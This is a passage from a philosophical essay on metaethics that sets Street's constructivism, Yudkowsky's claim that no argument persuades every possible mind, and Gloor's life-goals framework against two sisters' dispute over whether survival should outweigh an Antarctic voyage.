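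Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he hardly suffers on them. If captors locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday when the pain stopped bothering him. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On the Tuesday, a machine would make him believe it was Wednesday, so his usual calm wouldn't help. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

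This is a good reply to the part of Street's defence that makes Indy seem sane, but it doesn't refute her wider view. She can say that a man who chose Tuesday, and whose values were all consistent, would be very strange but not mistaken. She accepts the same about an imaginary Caligula who is perfectly coherent and wants above all to torture people. Others could condemn him, and their own values would give them every reason to stop him, but he might have no reason to stop himself. Many people think that is reason enough to reject her view.

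Street in turn asks how a realist could know that human beings, rather than Caligula or the grass-counter, have found the true values. She thinks that if the truth doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, believing we have found it is like believing we hold the winning ticket in a huge lottery. A realist can answer that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, and nothing similar makes "agony is bad" and "counting grass matters most" equally likely. That seems a fair answer about agony, which people know from having felt it. The same answer would help Ruth much less, because few people find it as obvious that a longer life is better whatever it contains.

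Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, raises five objections to the supposed advantages of Street's theory. One difficulty concerns people whose values conflict. A man may say that staying alive comes first and still smoke, ride a motorcycle and refuse to see a doctor. People like him are far more common than a Caligula whose values are all coherent, and Street needs a way to decide which of the man's attitudes count as his values and which as lapses.

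If Street is right and Ruth's values all depend on survival, she ought to act on them and has reason to give up anything that shortens her life. Nora starts from different values, so she has different reasons. Ruth can offer her statistics or remind her of people who would miss her, but these will give Nora a reason to stay home only if they connect with something she already cares about.

### Arguments that would persuade every mind

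In his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky denies that any argument could persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and hearing an argument changes its state. For any system that an argument convinces, one could in principle build another that hears the same argument and isn't convinced. Even if we count only the minds that a trillion bits could describe, there are about two to the power of a trillion designs, and a single exception makes a claim about all of them false.

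Arguments can fail to persuade some possible minds in logic as well as in ethics. One could build a mind that accepts "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "it is raining", but never concludes that the streets are wet. That isn't a reason to doubt the conclusion. Yudkowsky doesn't infer from such failures that all values are equally good, and he still thinks some things are right. A realist like Parfit can agree with him about persuasion, since an argument can be sound even if some minds can't follow it.

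But his point does count against anyone who hopes to prove to all thinking beings that survival is important. A machine whose goal was to be switched off might understand every argument in Spinoza and Rand and still switch itself off. Korsgaard could say that such a machine isn't a proper agent, but that wouldn't stop it, and somebody might actually build Enoch's shmagent.

The sisters are much more alike than two minds picked at random from all possible minds. They both dislike pain, love their parents and would be sorry to miss the next thirty years. Ruth may therefore persuade Nora to wear a better life jacket, or even to stay at home, by appealing to things they both want. If this works, it will be because Nora already wants those things, and the same argument might not persuade someone who doesn't.

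### Goals that people adopt

If reason doesn't pick out a final goal, people still need goals to live by. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Lukas Gloor rejects realism and thinks that people adopt their most important goals in much the same way as they choose careers.

Gloor defines a life goal as something a person wants for its own sake and pursues with an "optimizing mindset". Someone with a life goal tries to keep it from changing, pursues it in every part of life and looks for better ways to achieve it. Most people have only what he calls life plans. A doctor, for example, may care a great deal about saving lives at the hospital but never think about saving any outside it. Ruth may avoid the ship just because she dislikes the sea. By Gloor's definition, survival is her life goal only if she also wears a seat belt, has her blood pressure checked and would move away from a flood plain.

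Gloor uses a winter weekend to illustrate how people choose. Someone deciding whether to go skiing imagines the slopes and the queues, then staying in a warm room and feeling she has missed something. She usually knows roughly how pleasant each would be. The choice is hard because she wants both comfort and an active life, so she keeps redescribing the options until one feels like hers. If she chooses skiing, she comes to see "warm and cozy" as "lazy and boring". Gloor thinks people make much larger choices the same way. They imagine futures with different goals and commit to the one they are most satisfied with now, even if they don't expect it to make them happiest.

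One of his examples is whether to organise one's life around surviving for a billion years or to enjoy life as it comes and not worry too much about dying this century. He thinks there is more than one defensible answer. Someone who chose the billion years would have to treat her happiness over the next few decades as almost irrelevant compared with improving her chances of being alive later. People who enjoy planning and preparing for disasters might like living this way, but others would find it bleak. They may find accepting death a relief and come to value that freedom for its own sake.

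Other goals are about how a person lives, and are hard to express as an amount of anything. Gloor suggests that Achilles wanted to be the bravest warrior, and so he joined every battle without working out whether he would survive it. If he had wanted as much fame as possible, he should have been more careful, because a warrior who dies in his first fight wins little fame. Nora's wish to be the sort of person who goes to the Antarctic could be a goal like his, in which case an estimate of her life expectancy wouldn't show that she had chosen badly.

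This is a believable description of how many people make up their minds, but it isn't clear that they always adopt goals rather than discover them. When the skier pictures the cold and the queues, she may be finding out what she already wants. Gloor says that he gives no direct arguments here for what anyone ought to value, and that he argued against realism elsewhere. A realist could accept nearly all of his account of the psychology and still think that some of the goals people adopt this way are mistakes.

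Gloor allows some criticism of people's goals. He imagines a woman with agoraphobia who decides that her goal in life is to spend happy moments close to her house. She seems to have turned a way of coping with fear into an ideal, though he finds it hard to say exactly what separates her case from an unusual but healthy choice. He asks whether people untroubled by the thought of dying this century might have done the same, and whether they ought to pursue much longer lives. He generally leans heavily towards respecting people's goals, and doubts them mainly when someone hasn't seriously considered the alternatives. So Nora could reasonably ask Ruth whether she has ever pictured herself on the ship.
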